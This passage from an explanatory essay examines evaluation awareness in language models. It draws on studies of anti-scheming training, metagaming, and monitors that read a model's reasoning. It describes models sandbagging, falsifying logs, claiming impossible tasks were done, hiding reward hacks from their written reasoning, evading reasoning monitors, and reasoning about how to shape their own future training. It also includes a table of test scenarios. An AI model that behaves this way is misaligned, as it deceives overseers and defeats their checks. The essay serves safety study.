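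A detector or steering method that works on an organism could therefore fail on a natural case. There is some evidence that steering also affects models without a planted marker. Abdelnabi and Salem steered several open reasoning models towards or away from test awareness in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* and found that this changed safety behaviour differently in different models. But they had no known answer, so they could not check whether the steered models behaved as they would in deployment.

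The usual reply is that planted cases are still useful for ruling methods out. Donnelly and colleagues consider theirs an easy setting, because the organism relies on conspicuous cues and signals its conclusion with a symbol. A developer would have little reason to trust a detector on a subtler, natural case if it fails on this one.

This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the planted signal is a fair test. In Risso and colleagues' data, a standard correction worked acceptably for some purposes when it used all the genes but badly when it used only spike-ins, because the spike-ins behaved oddly. A detector could also fail on an organism because the special training moved the information the detector reads, and still work on an ordinary model. Donnelly and colleagues tested one organism made from one model. Repeating the test with other models and training methods would help show whether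 the detectors or the organism caused the failures, though Donnelly and colleagues warn that each new organism takes a lot of resources to build.

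## Anti-scheming training, where the correction changed what the model noticed

Donnelly and colleagues tested their detectors on a model whose planted habit stayed the same. But a developer who finds real misbehaviour will try to train it away, and the training may also change how readily the model recognizes a test. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training against scheming. As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarize it, the trained models behaved covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation. A model that recognizes more tests may behave better only in tests, so some of the improvement could disappear in real use.

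### Tests that tempt a model to deceive

Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe and reuse five of the study's tests in a follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

| Situation | Covert response |
|---|---|
| The model privately answers a survey that will affect what it can do in a later deployment, and a safety board then asks for a copy | Giving the board different answers |
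| The model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its release | Getting answers wrong on purpose |
| The model receives a coding task that nobody could complete | Claiming to have completed it |
| The model is under strong pressure to meet a goal and has to log values above a set limit | Falsifying the log |
| The model plays a repeated game in which players cooperate or defect | Using deception to score more |

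OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the study, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In these tests, its reasoning occasionally included remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment".

Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would be weak evidence that noticing the test affects its behavior. A crude test might be both easy to recognize and easy to pass. The model would then behave better in the runs where it mentioned a test, even if noticing the test had no effect.

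Schoen and colleagues therefore intervened on the reasoning. Covert behaviour rose when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they added reasoning about being evaluated. The crudeness of a test can't explain these changes, because the researchers chose which runs contained the reasoning. The two interventions also had opposite effects, so it is less likely that the changes came merely from interfering with the reasoning.

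### How much of the improvement depends on awareness

The intervention shows that awareness affects covert behaviour, but not how much of the improvement from training came from extra awareness. An example with invented numbers shows why that share is hard to estimate.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that mention a test | 20% | 60% |
| Covert actions in those runs | 5% | 2% |
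| Covert actions in all other runs | 20% | 10% |
| Covert actions overall | 17% | 5.2% |

Training cuts the overall rate by 11.8 percentage points. If the trained model had mentioned tests in only 20% of runs, like the original, its rate would have been 8.4%, so the extra awareness accounts for 3.2 points, or 27% of the improvement. If we instead take the original model and raise only its share of aware runs to 60%, its rate falls from 17% to 11%, so awareness accounts for 6 points, or 51%. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because training also reduced the gap in rates between aware and other runs from 15 points to 8.

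Awareness that the model never writes down is a bigger problem. Suppose that in half of the trained model's other runs, it silently recognized the test and acted covertly 2% of the time. Its rate in the remaining runs would have to be 18% to give the 10% in the table. If the original model had no silent awareness, then training lowered the rate in runs without any awareness only from 20% to 18%, and nearly all the improvement would depend on recognizing tests. Suppressing the written remarks would not reveal this if the model still recognized the test silently.

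Vishwarupe and colleagues say only that part of the observed improvement may have come through the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Reasoning about graders before any safety training

Anti-scheming training may not be the only reason that awareness rose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's earlier training, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve the model's abilities. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks, yet the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced awareness that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on tests of hard engineering tasks.

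They also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model that looks for hidden tests of its code is metagaming, whether or not its reasoning treats the whole situation as an evaluation. Metagaming rose on both the alignment and engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in the log test metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

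One experiment suggests that the model wasn't simply getting better at spotting tests. In the sandbagging test, the prompt says that the model is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared this with a version that also announced the evaluation but said that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

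More reasoning about oversight also did not make o3 behave better at this stage. In the survey test, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. A model can correctly recognize a test of honesty and still wrongly guess that the grader rewards following instructions above all else. The effect of awareness therefore depends on what the model thinks the grader rewards, and the direction of the effect that Schoen and colleagues found in their intervention may not hold for every model or test.

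OpenAI then gave o3 its ordinary alignment training, which is separate from the experimental anti-scheming training. Between the end of the earlier stage and release, metagaming changed very differently from test to test:

- On the impossible coding task, it barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- On the sandbagging test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- On the log test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

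Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations for the apparent success on the log test. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. They were still working on ways to tell the two explanations apart.

A model's reasoning can become harder to recognize even when it stays visible. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it. A filter that searched for the word "evaluation" would have missed these terms, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to find them.

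### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google gives clearer evidence that training can hide a signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, solutions that earn a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

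During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
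| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, so the 61% drop in vocabulary is a poor measure of either change. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the training was working, even though hacking had become more common.

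Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. These are only two small runs, and the penalty was for reward hacking rather than evaluation awareness. But the same thing could happen if a developer penalized a model for writing that it was in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give this warning about metagaming and extend it to training against probes, which a model could also learn to avoid.

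### A scanner does not adapt to ComBat

ComBat works because the site effect doesn't change while researchers estimate and remove it. Scanners drift and hospitals replace parts, but never in response to a statistician's adjustment.

Training changes the model that produces the measurements. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs and 6% of deployment runs, and the developer trains it until it never misbehaves in tests. The model might now behave well everywhere, or it might have learned to recognize the tests it used to miss and still misbehave in 6% of deployment runs. The test results are the same in both cases, but the evaluation-deployment gap has gone from −4 percentage points to zero in the first and to −6 in the second. Subtracting the old gap from the new test result would wrongly predict 4% misbehavior in deployment in both cases.

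Domain-adversarial training is a partial counterpart in imaging, where the network adapts to the site classifier. But the scanner stays the same, so researchers can train a new classifier or scan another travelling subject. With a language model, the system being measured is also the one that adapts.

Some adaptation may continue after release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then train models to do well on them. This process would miss misbehaviour that occurs only when the model correctly judges that nobody is watching, so repeated rounds could favour it.

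A model may even anticipate the correction. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some examples it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. In others it asked for its output to be left out of training, or considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Developers would want a model to avoid bad habits, but a model with harmful aims could use the same reasoning to protect those aims.

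### Awareness in the newest models

Published rates of evaluation awareness rise and fall from one model to the next. The news site Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo found voiced awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, but 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives Apollo's figure as 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 27.7% at the high setting, below the 43% Forkast reported. The figures evidently depend on the version, the tests and the amount of reasoning, so a fall like Sol's may be weak evidence of what the model recognizes.

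Astra's test results improved along with its awareness of being tested. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo was reluctant to draw conclusions from such low rates, partly because of Astra's awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI tries to find the runs where awareness matters by looking for what it calls oversight gaming, in which the model acts on its reasoning about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the test's meaning. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether this happened. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement isn't causal evidence. GPT-5.4 Thinking interprets an explanation that Astra wrote, whereas Schoen and colleagues changed a model's reasoning and observed what the model did.

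Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and telling it about a monitor could make it write less, which sometimes let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. Its ability to control what it wrote grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning. So a penalty like Google's can hide a signal, but the signal may also fade without one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found even more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra, which was also better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's. Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as lost ground because he thinks such tests become more misleading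 as models improve.

Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, also reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed awareness that it was being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% for voiced awareness in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came from an automated audit that also scored internal signs of awareness.

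### Noticing a test without behaving differently

A rise in awareness does not necessarily mean that training has failed, because more capable models should be better at recognizing tests, just as they are better at recognizing other kinds of text. o3's awareness grew before OpenAI had given it any safety training. To measure how much anti-scheming training adds to this awareness, researchers could train a second copy of the model on ordinary tasks for the same length of time and compare the two.

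A model that behaves well for its own reasons can also notice a test without changing its behaviour. If the trained model in the invented example acted covertly in 2% of runs whether or not it mentioned a test, its overall rate would be 2% however often it mentioned one. Astra's data-labelling results could fit this pattern. It produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, as one would expect if it cared about the harm. But the explanation may also have revealed what the test was measuring.

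Awareness of being tested sometimes makes a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. Clearer instructions reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating, and noted that in past security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

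Samples from real use give some evidence of how often models think about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. A model that behaved well only when it wrote about being watched would have almost no reason to behave well in deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using models' written reasoning to check other ways of detecting metagaming, before it becomes harder to read.
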